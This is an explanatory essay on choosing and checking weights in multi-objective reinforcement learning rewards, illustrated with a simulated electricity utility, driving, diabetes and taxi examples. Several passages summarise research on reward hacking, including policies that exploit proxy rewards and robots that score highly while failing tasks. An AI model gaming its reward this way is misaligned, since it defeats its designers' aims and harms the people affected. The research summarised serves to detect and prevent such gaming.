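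In a second task, a network for recognising handwritten digits could use at most half of its connections. Finding a suitable fixed penalty took seven training runs. The first two, with weights of 0.001 and 1, left 84.5% and 25.3% of the connections active. Five more runs brought the share to 50.5%, within the tolerance of one percentage point. Ramirez and colleagues say that removing too many connections hurts performance, but accuracy on the training data was at least 99.96% in all seven runs, so a poor weight mostly wasted computing time here.

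Adjusting the multiplier made each run about 5% slower in the first task and 2% slower in the second. Both tasks use supervised learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, the policy also changes which situations the program encounters, which can make a multiplier harder to control.

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested several ways of enforcing limits on simulated robots. In four navigation tasks, the robots had to reach goals without too many collisions. Of the four comparison methods, two that adjust multipliers or use a similar technique broke a limit in at least one task. A third kept within the limits but performed poorly in the single-robot tasks.

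Their own method, CoMOGA, does not use multipliers. At each step, it uses linear approximations of how each quantity will change to calculate the smallest policy change that improves every objective and stays within the limits. It stayed within the limits in all four navigation tasks and in two walking tasks. When the researchers replaced its handling of limits with multipliers in the walking tasks, training became unstable. These results show that the training method matters, but the researchers did not test fixed penalties, so it remains unclear whether multipliers work better than penalties.

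### What can go wrong with a limit

Someone has to choose the limit. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that constrained reinforcement learning merely shifts the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints. In the pricing example, setting the limit at $1,000 instead of $1,422 would raise the price from $46.67 to $55.28, as would lowering a fixed ratio from 0.5 to 0.21.

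Ramirez and colleagues argue that a limit makes the choice visible. A company can lower a penalty weight and call it routine tuning, but anyone can see when it raises the highest permitted bill. This is a good reason for a regulator to prefer limits, even when a penalty would lead to the same policy. The researchers accept that a penalty suits a quantity with no natural threshold.

A limit gives the operator no reason to do better than required. If a household's daily bill may not exceed $7.00, a profit-maximising utility lowers it from $7.20 to $7.00 and stops. It would stop there even if lowering the bill by another dollar cost the utility only 87 cents, as in the earlier example of an ordinary hour.

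The standard method also limits an average, as in Kim and colleagues' definition. A $10 limit on the average daily bill allows 19 days at $5 and one at $105. To protect individual households, the limit has to apply to each household or to the highest bills, as the London tariff study found.

Meeting a limit in a simulator does not guarantee meeting it in reality. Without credits, a household that uses 2 kWh an hour pays $7.20 a day in DR-Gym, which is within a daily limit of $8. If heating during a freeze doubled its use, it would pay $14.40, but DR-Gym's fixed load profiles don't include that increase. Ramirez and colleagues note that penalties have the same weakness.

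Some limits are impossible to meet. Kim and colleagues' proof that their method converges assumes that at least one policy satisfies every limit with room to spare. DR-Gym's average budget allows $2 of credits per household per day, enough to lower the average bill from $7.20 to $5.20 if consumption stays the same. If the average bill were limited to $5.00, the multiplier would keep rising until profit hardly mattered, and training would increasingly favour anything that made households use less. According to Ramirez and colleagues, a multiplier that keeps growing is a useful warning that the limit may be impossible to meet.

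A policy can violate even a feasible limit during training. In the pricing table, customers receive less than the required surplus in each of the first four rounds because the multiplier starts at zero. This shortfall is harmless in a simulator, but not if the company experiments on real customers.

### Strict priority

A designer can rank objectives instead of weighting them. Under strict priority, the program first finds the policies that are best for the top objective and uses the next objective only to choose among them. If consumers come first, no gain in profit can justify a loss to them.

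In the pricing example, giving consumers strict priority over profit makes the product free and costs the company $2,000. Every consumer-to-profit weight ratio of 1.2 or more has the same effect, so strict priority is no different here from a very large weight. Putting profit first leads to the monopoly price of $60, because only that price maximises profit and there is no tie to break in customers' favour.

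A more useful version of the rule allows some slack. If the company must keep at least 90% of its maximum profit, it can lower the price to $47.35, which costs the company $160 and gives customers $586. The rule is now a constraint whose limit depends on the maximum profit.

CoMOGA gives limits strict priority over objectives during training. If the current policy breaks a limit, the next update is calculated only to restore compliance. The full method, which includes this step, satisfied every limit in Kim and colleagues' six constrained tasks. However, it also rules out any change that makes an objective worse, so the researchers warn that it may find only a narrow range of the possible trade-offs.

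Strict priority can also rank people by how well off they are. The egalitarian rule makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on. It would reject a policy that lowered the smallest benefit by one cent, even if everyone else gained $1,000.

### Counting gains to the worst-off more

Concave welfare functions are less extreme. They give more weight to an extra dollar for someone who has little than for someone who has a lot, but a large enough gain for the better-off person can still outweigh a small loss for the other. A common choice is Nash welfare, the geometric mean of everyone's benefits, which for two parties is the square root of the product of their benefits.

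In the pricing example, the product of profit and consumer surplus is highest at a price of $40, with a profit of $1,200 and a surplus of $1,800. The best price stays the same if the company records its profit in cents, because this multiplies the product by 100 at every price. Nash welfare also avoids the jump at a switching point. Suppose the company starts with $120 and its customers with $20, and a rebate moves money between them. Nash welfare is highest with a rebate of $50, which leaves each side with $70.

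The result depends on what counts as zero. If customers started with $60, the best rebate would be $30. Measuring consumer benefit from a different starting point therefore changes the policy, much as a different weight would. Nash welfare also has no meaning for negative values. DR-Gym measures consumers only by what they pay, and a utility can lose money in a price spike, so neither side's measure can be used in Nash welfare without changes.

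In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Fan, Peng and colleagues trained a simulated taxi to serve passengers on several routes, each with its own score. Their method tracks each route's accumulated score and favours routes where it is low. It reached the highest Nash welfare of the methods they tested and the second-highest total. A weighted sum concentrated on the easy routes and had the highest total but the lowest Nash welfare, even though the researchers had searched for the best weights.

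In a second simulation, agents collected gold, gems and swords. With all three valued equally, the agent trained on a weighted sum neglected swords. When the researchers raised the value of swords to 50, it collected swords and ignored gems. The agent trained on Nash welfare collected roughly the same mix both times.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives a small example of the same difficulty. In the time available, a taxi can complete three trips in neighbourhood A, two in neighbourhood B, or one in each. No choice of weights gives the balanced option the highest score, and the same is true of the submarine's middle treasure.

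They then tested a new method on taxi problems with two to five queues of passengers, using ten random starts for each problem. The next table gives the average Nash welfare.

| Queues | Peng and colleagues' method | Fan and colleagues' method | Equal fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.56 | 5.34 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 2.80 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 1.60 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 1.18 | 0 |

A score of zero means that at least one queue received no service. The new method did not always score highest. When the goal was to maximise the smallest benefit with two queues, alternating between them scored 4.07 and the new method scored 3.00.

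The main weakness is the amount of computation required. Fan and colleagues prove that even coming arbitrarily close to the best Nash welfare is intractable in general. Peng and colleagues' method can come close when there are few objectives, but it has to consider many combinations of past rewards. With 100 levels per objective, there are 10,000 combinations for two objectives and 10 billion for five, so treating DR-Gym's 50 households as separate objectives would be infeasible.

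Another welfare function, the generalised Gini, ranks people from worst-off to best-off and gives the most weight to the worst-off. Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train policies for wildlife conservation, resource collection and online advertising. Their methods had the highest Gini welfare in all three, although partly because they were trained on that measure and the comparison methods were not.

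Their further claim that a weighted sum can always find a policy that is best under this function does not hold for deterministic policies in the taxi example. With weights of 0.9 for the worse-off neighbourhood and 0.1 for the other, the balanced option scores highest at 1, compared with 0.3 for three trips in A and 0.2 for two trips in B, but no weighted sum selects it.

Choosing A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time scores even higher, because each neighbourhood then averages 1.2 trips. But on any single day, one neighbourhood gets no taxi. Fan et al. and Peng et al. therefore calculate welfare for each episode and then average it. This makes the problem harder, but it prevents a policy that is fair only on average from scoring as fair.

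### Planning for several plausible weights

If nobody knows the right weights, a program can choose the policy with the best worst-case score across a range of them. In the earlier example, policy A gives 10 to both parties, while policy B gives 14 to the operator and 7 to consumers.

| Policy | Score if profit has weight 0.6 | Score if profit has weight 0.4 | Worst score | Largest loss compared with the other policy |
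|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.2 |
| B | 11.2 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 0.2 |

Policy A has the better worst score, so this rule selects it and avoids the mistake of training with a profit weight of 0.6 when the true weight is 0.4. A designer could instead minimise the largest loss from choosing the wrong policy, which would select B. If the designer considers only profit weights from 0.5 to 0.6, B scores better throughout, so the worst-score rule also selects B and does not protect against a true weight of 0.4.

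The generalised Gini function is a special case of worst-case planning. Siddique and colleagues write it as the lowest score over all the ways of assigning a fixed set of weights to the objectives. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it equals the worst score in the table. Their experiments therefore suggest that worst-case planning is workable, but did not test what happens when the designer's weights are wrong.

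Bayesian methods assign a probability to each set of weights. Averaging a policy's scores over those weights does not make the choice robust, because with linear rewards this is the same as using the average weights. If profit weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are equally likely, their average is 0.5, and B scores higher, 10.5 to 10. A robust version has to put more emphasis on the weights under which a policy does badly, for example by maximising the CVaR of its score across plausible weights.

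The probabilities can come from the designer's choice of reward. Inverse reward design, a method from 2017, treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind, rather than as a rule for every situation. Suppose a designer tests DR-Gym only in ordinary hours like the one in the earlier example. Every ratio of consumer to revenue weight above 0.87 then leads to the same decision to pay a credit. The chosen ratio of 1.67 is therefore weak evidence that the designer wanted that exact trade-off, and a program that later gained control of the retail price should account for other ratios too.

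*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) applies a related idea to individual rewards. The method trains several estimates of future reward and collects several ratings of each action. When the estimates or the ratings disagree, it gives the reward less weight. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking than with comparison methods, but the ratings came from simulated people. The method also assumes that errors are larger where there is more disagreement. If all the raters overlook the same harm, their ratings agree and the method does not detect it.

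### Staying close to a trusted policy

A program can also avoid some bad outcomes by staying close to behaviour that people have already accepted. Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of reward hacking on this idea. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under a trusted policy. Reward hacking happens when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy.

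This definition is narrower than Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable reward, which nearly every imperfect proxy meets. It does not count a mediocre policy that beats the trusted one as hacking, and it excludes rewards that were never sensible. But, like Pan and colleagues' detectors, it misses any harm the trusted policy already does.

The safeguard penalizes distance from the trusted policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this limits how much true reward can be lost, though their bound is slightly weaker than the later one by Liu, Sun and Zheng described above. The weaker the correlation between the rewards, the larger the penalty has to be.

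Many systems measure the distance between two policies by comparing the actions they take in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this can miss the effects of small changes that build up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked similar to the trusted one, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. They therefore compare how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. To estimate the difference, they train a second network to tell the two policies' records apart.

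The next table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better). The distance penalties use the chi-squared measure from the paper's theorem.

| Simulation | Trusted policy | Proxy without a penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
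| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as actions | not tested |

Without a penalty, every proxy led to a worse result than the trusted policy, but with the penalty on situations and actions, every result was better. In the traffic and glucose simulations, this penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. It achieved only 11% in the pandemic simulation, where the proxy leaves out political cost. Staying close to familiar behaviour prevented a disaster there but didn't lead to a good policy.

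In the glucose simulation, the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy favours cheap insulin, which reverses the roles in Pan and colleagues' experiment. A distance penalty cannot determine which of the two rewards people should care about.

The safeguard also brings back the problem of choosing a weight, because its penalty needs one. The theory gives a formula for this weight, but it requires the correlation with the true reward, which is usually unknown. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several weights and reported the one with the highest true reward, which a designer who can't observe the true reward can't do. The penalty on situations and actions did well over a wider range of weights than the penalty on actions alone, so a moderate error in its weight should matter less.

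### Which fault each safeguard addresses

| Safeguard | Wrong weight | Missing objective | Bad measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on harm | Yes, if the limit is right and feasible | Only if someone adds a limit for it | No |
| Strict priority | Yes, if the order is right | No | No, and a badly measured top objective overrides everything else |
| Concave welfare | Partly, by preventing extreme imbalances | No | Nash welfare corrects only a wrong scale |
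| Worst case over weights | Yes, if the range includes the true weights | Only if one of the candidate rewards includes it | Only if one of the candidate rewards measures it correctly |
| Closeness to a trusted policy | Partly | Partly | Partly |

As Singha notes, an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a faulty reward. In DR-Gym, for example, a household may turn off its heating to save money. The lower bill satisfies a limit on bills, and giving low bills top priority encourages this outcome. Considering other weights on the same bill does not help either. A limit on how cold homes may get would address the problem directly, but only if someone thinks of it and can measure indoor temperatures. A penalty for straying from the existing credit programme could discourage a sharp rise in unheated homes even if nobody has specified that harm, provided that the comparison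 includes something that changes when homes go cold, such as electricity use.

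## How can weights be chosen and checked before use?

Weights are easier to judge when expressed as an exchange rate between consumer savings and operator margin. In DR-Gym, $1 off consumers' bills adds 0.5 to the reward and $1 of operator margin adds 0.3, before the overall scaling factor. Leaving the risk term aside, $1 off bills counts as much as $1.67 of margin. Anyone who wouldn't give up $1.60 of margin to save consumers $1 disagrees with these weights.

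The same division converts grid stress into dollars. An hour with a stress score of 1 instead of 0 lowers the reward by 0.2, as much as losing $0.67 of margin per building, or about $33 across all 50 buildings. A grid engineer probably has no opinion on whether 0.2 is a good weight, but may have one on whether relieving an hour of maximum stress is worth $33.

### How many crashes are worth the trip?

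An exchange rate is harder to judge when a small, steady gain comes with a small chance of disaster. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed a test for this in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They add up the reward for a trip where the car reaches its destination, one where it crashes halfway, and one where it stays parked. They then calculate the crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked, which they call the indifference point. If people would find that crash rate unacceptable, the reward is wrong.

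Suppose a reward gives one point per kilometre and subtracts 50 for a crash. A successful 10 km trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0, and crashing halfway scores 5 − 50 = −45. Driving scores higher on average than staying parked if the car completes more than 4.5 trips for every crash, which means crashing less than once every 50 km. With a penalty of only 4, crashing halfway would score 1, so even a certain crash would score higher than staying parked.

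Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on self-driving cars, examined ten closely and could apply the test to nine. In seven of the nine, crashing halfway scored higher than staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine rewards allowed 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as the researchers estimated for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The estimate is rough, and one of the rewards was for a racing video game, but neither explains a gap of that size.

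Some designers may deliberately keep the crash penalty low, because a driving program that crashes often at first might learn never to move if the penalty were high. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

The test also works for a utility. Suppose a utility could drop its insurance against price spikes and save 50 cents per household per day. On a day with a severe spike, each household would pay an extra $1,000, all of which goes to power producers. With DR-Gym's two money weights, the daily saving adds 0.15 to the reward and the spike subtracts 500. Dropping the insurance raises the total reward if such spikes are more than 3,333 days apart, or about nine years. With the weights swapped, the threshold is 1,200 days, a little over three years. A regulator can compare these thresholds with the history of price spikes.

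Knox and colleagues also propose expressing every outcome in money, based on what people would pay for it, so that designers can add up outcomes with different units without choosing weights. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which makes removing a one-in-a-million risk of death worth $11.60. But adding dollars without weights is the same as choosing a weight ratio of 1 between consumers and the operator. What people would pay also depends on their income, so a cold home would count for less if the household is poor.

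### Tuning rewards by trial and error

Few designers seem to make such calculations. In the driving review, all eight research teams that described how they designed their rewards had adjusted them until the car drove well enough. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

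Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design a reward. All had studied or used reinforcement learning, and 17 were PhD students. In the task, a simulated creature lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to maximize the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

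Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted an invalid reward, meaning that even the best policy under that reward failed the task in some layouts. Twenty-five of the rewards were valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 were valid when they were in opposite corners. A reward that works in the situations its designer had in mind can fail in new ones, as Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues argued in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017).

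Participants made these mistakes mainly because they judged each situation on its own. Most of them (83%) ranked the four combinations of hunger and thirst from worst to best and assigned numbers in that order, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, because going to the food risks a penalty for being both hungry and thirsty. Adding up the reward for a whole episode, as Knox and colleagues do, would have exposed the mistake before training.

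Many participants also overfitted their reward to the algorithm they were using. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. For 15 of them (68%), a reward they had rejected did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, the rejected reward scored about 138,000 over all of training and the final one about 1,000. This criterion is broad, because a reward counts as overfitted even if it is the best choice for the other two algorithms.

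A larger computer experiment supports the finding. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards with one algorithm at discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, and the three resulting rankings of the rewards were almost unrelated. One reward scored about 13,000 at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 94,000 at 0.8. All of this evidence comes from one toy task, but it is a reason to check weights again after any change of algorithm or settings, including a switch to the risk-aware algorithms that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues suggest trying in DR-Gym.

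Rewards designed by a language model still need to be checked. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined rewards that two automated systems, Eureka and URDP, produced for 20 robot manipulation tasks. With 10.4% of Eureka's rewards and 4.7% of URDP's, the robot scored highly while failing the task. Another 21.2% of Eureka's and 12.6% of URDP's gave the robot almost nothing to learn from.

### Checking the trained policy

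Calculations on paper assume that training finds the best policy, so a designer also has to test the policy the program learned. This usually requires a simulator, because real systems do not have separate environments for training and evaluation, as Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues note in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020).

The simplest check is to report each objective separately. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that has to increase engagement and revenue, reduce costs, maintain diversity and ensure fairness. A single total can hide a loss on any of these. In DR-Gym, a policy with a daily margin of $3.00 and a bill of $7.00 per household has the same weighted sum as one with a margin of $2.00 and a bill of $6.40. The check should also cover electricity use, since a bill can fall because a household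 has gone without electricity it needed.

The designer should then vary the weights around the chosen values and retrain each time. The next table shows what this sweep should find in a simplified version of DR-Gym. Each hour, the utility pays either no credit or a credit of $0.05 per kWh, and the credit lowers demand from 100 to 90 kWh. The wholesale price is $0.05 for eight hours, $0.12 for ten and $0.18 for six. The revenue weight stays at 0.3, and the calculation leaves out stress, risk and the budget.

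| Consumer weight | Hours with a credit | Daily saving per household | Daily loss to the utility per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 24 | $2.88 | $2.34 |
| 0.30 | 24 | $2.88 | $2.34 |
| 0.26 | 16 | $1.92 | $1.46 |
| 0.22 | 6 | $0.72 | $0.50 |
| 0.18 | 0 | $0.00 | $0.00 |

The consumer weight could fall from 0.50 to 0.28 without changing the policy. Below that, households lose their credits in three steps, at weights of about 0.275, 0.24 and 0.21. If a designer chose 0.28, a slightly different wholesale price or household response could be enough to cause the first loss of credits.

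A real sweep needs several random seeds for each weight. In DR-Gym, simulating five weights with five seeds each would take about a week if the runs were done one after another. If policies change sharply between neighbouring weights, a few more runs at intermediate weights can locate the jump, and detectors for aberrant policies may help to spot it. The jump is not necessarily an error, but someone should compare the outcomes on both sides before choosing a weight.

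Breaking outcomes down by group can show who gains from a policy. In the earlier example of a $0.05 credit, DR-Gym's "eco-conscious" households would save the most, almost 12 cents each in an hour. Price-sensitive households would save nearly as much, but 43% of their savings would come from using less electricity, compared with 21% for reluctant households. A real utility would also need to compare groups by income, type of heating and medical need.

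The policy should also be tested on extreme events that were absent from training. In DR-Gym's seven-day winter-storm test, the base chance that a price storm starts in a given hour rises from 0.5% to 8%. A policy trained on one-day episodes would receive unfamiliar inputs in this test, because the state includes the day within the episode and the total credits paid so far. A bad result might therefore be due to these inputs instead of the weights. Training on week-long episodes without storms would separate the two causes. DR-Gym also accepts other demand data, so a tester could add the extra heating demand that a freeze would cause.

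Ordinary events can reveal more than events that look extreme. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method for choosing test situations that expose flaws in a reward. In experiments with simulated designers, it worked better than choosing the situations that looked most difficult. In one of the useful tests it chose, the self-driving car crashed on a road with only two other cars. For a utility, an ordinary afternoon is a better test for swapped weights than a storm.

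Designers should keep some tests unused until the weights are final, because adjusting the weights after every failed test may produce weights that suit those tests but few other situations.

### Learning from people's choices

People who can't name an exchange rate may still be able to choose between outcomes. Someone who would give up $1.20 of margin, but not $1.50, to take $1 off bills has a ratio of consumer weight to revenue weight between 1.2 and 1.5. Preference learning collects many such choices and searches for the reward that best explains them. It usually assumes that the more one record of behaviour exceeds another in total reward, the more likely people are to choose it.

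Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use these choices to repair an existing reward instead of learning a new one:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Show someone pairs of records, one from this policy and one from a reference policy, such as the one already in use.
3. Ask which record in each pair is better.
4. Fit a correction to the answers, add it to the original reward and repeat.

The method is designed to leave the original reward unchanged where it already ranks a pair correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, the method mainly lowers the reward for the worse record, because many faulty rewards score bad behaviour too highly.

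The researchers tested this in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, diabetes treatment and tomato watering, with three random seeds each. By the end, the method matched or outperformed every competing method in all four, and its policies were better than the reference policies. After only two corrections, it led in every simulation except traffic, where it tied with a method that learns a reward from scratch. In the diabetes simulation, the original reward prioritized the cost of treatment over the patient's health. The repaired reward led to better health than the reference policy, but training on it for much longer made the results worse.

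A computer, not people, generated the answers in these tests from the true reward, with some random errors, because collecting enough answers from experts would have been too expensive. The results therefore show that the method can recover a known aim from noisy choices, but not how well it works when people are inconsistent or misunderstand what they see.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, from July 2026, lets experts answer "incomparable" when they can't choose between two records. Suppose record A is one unit better than record B on both bills and margin. The differences add up to 2 and do not conflict, so the expert probably chooses A. If A is one unit better on bills but one unit worse on margin, the differences add up to zero and conflict, so the expert is more likely to answer "incomparable".

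The paper proves that a designer can learn only part of what the expert wants, even from unlimited answers of this kind. The designer can learn the equally weighted sum of the objectives and find the best policy for that sum. With two objectives, the designer cannot tell from the answers which is which or how strongly they conflict. A designer who sets weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on the learned objectives might be applying 0.6 and 0.4 to the true ones. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the same answers. The paper supports the method mostly with mathematics, along with a small grid-world example.

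People's choices can also be used to check a finished reward. In 2021, Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a reward matches its stakeholders' interests. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes such a measure, which compares the reward's ranking of behaviours with a person's. It warns that the result can mislead designers if the person's answers do not reflect that person's beliefs.

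### Whose preferences count?

All of these methods fit the reward to the people who answer the questions, and collecting more answers from the same people does not settle who should be asked. If an insurer had judged the diabetes records by cost, the same repair method would have shifted the reward towards cheaper treatment. The problem is worse for a utility, because the operator pays for the system and households bear many of its effects. Suppose six employees and five customers vote on whether to give up $1.50 of margin for every $1 off bills. If everyone votes for their own side, the proposal fails by one vote, and replacing one employee with a customer would be enough to pass it.

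Operators have a reasonable claim to set the weights because they know their costs, can respond quickly when conditions change and have to keep the service running. They also lose business if they treat customers badly and those customers can easily switch to a competitor, but customers of a local electricity monopoly can't switch. Letting an operator set the weights means letting it decide how much of its own profit to give up.

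A regulator can represent consumers without ignoring the company's finances, and can apply the same rule to every company. It can also require evidence, such as results for each group across a range of weights. But regulators usually know less about costs than the companies they oversee, as economic models of regulation assume, and they may be slow or too close to the industry.

The people affected by the weights know things that bills do not show, such as whether a household went cold to earn a credit. They also live with the results, which gives them a claim to be heard even when experts could predict what they would say. But their interests conflict. Households with electric cars can shift their use to cheap hours more easily than households with medical equipment, and the people at greatest risk may be the hardest to recruit for a panel. Current customers might also vote for bills so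 low that the utility can't afford repairs.

If nobody is assigned to choose the weights, the engineers who write the reward choose them by default. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) points out that a designer's role is ambiguous, because a designer may only supply information about how people do a task or may have the power to reorganise the setting in which they do it. Deciding how many dollars of operator margin a dollar off consumers' bills is worth belongs to the second role, and technical skill alone doesn't give an engineer the authority to make that decision.

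For a monopoly utility, these arguments favour dividing the work. Households can identify the harms the reward has to include, and the regulator can set limits and approve the exchange rate after seeing the sweep. The operator can then train the policy within those terms. A small online shop with many competitors would hardly need such a procedure.
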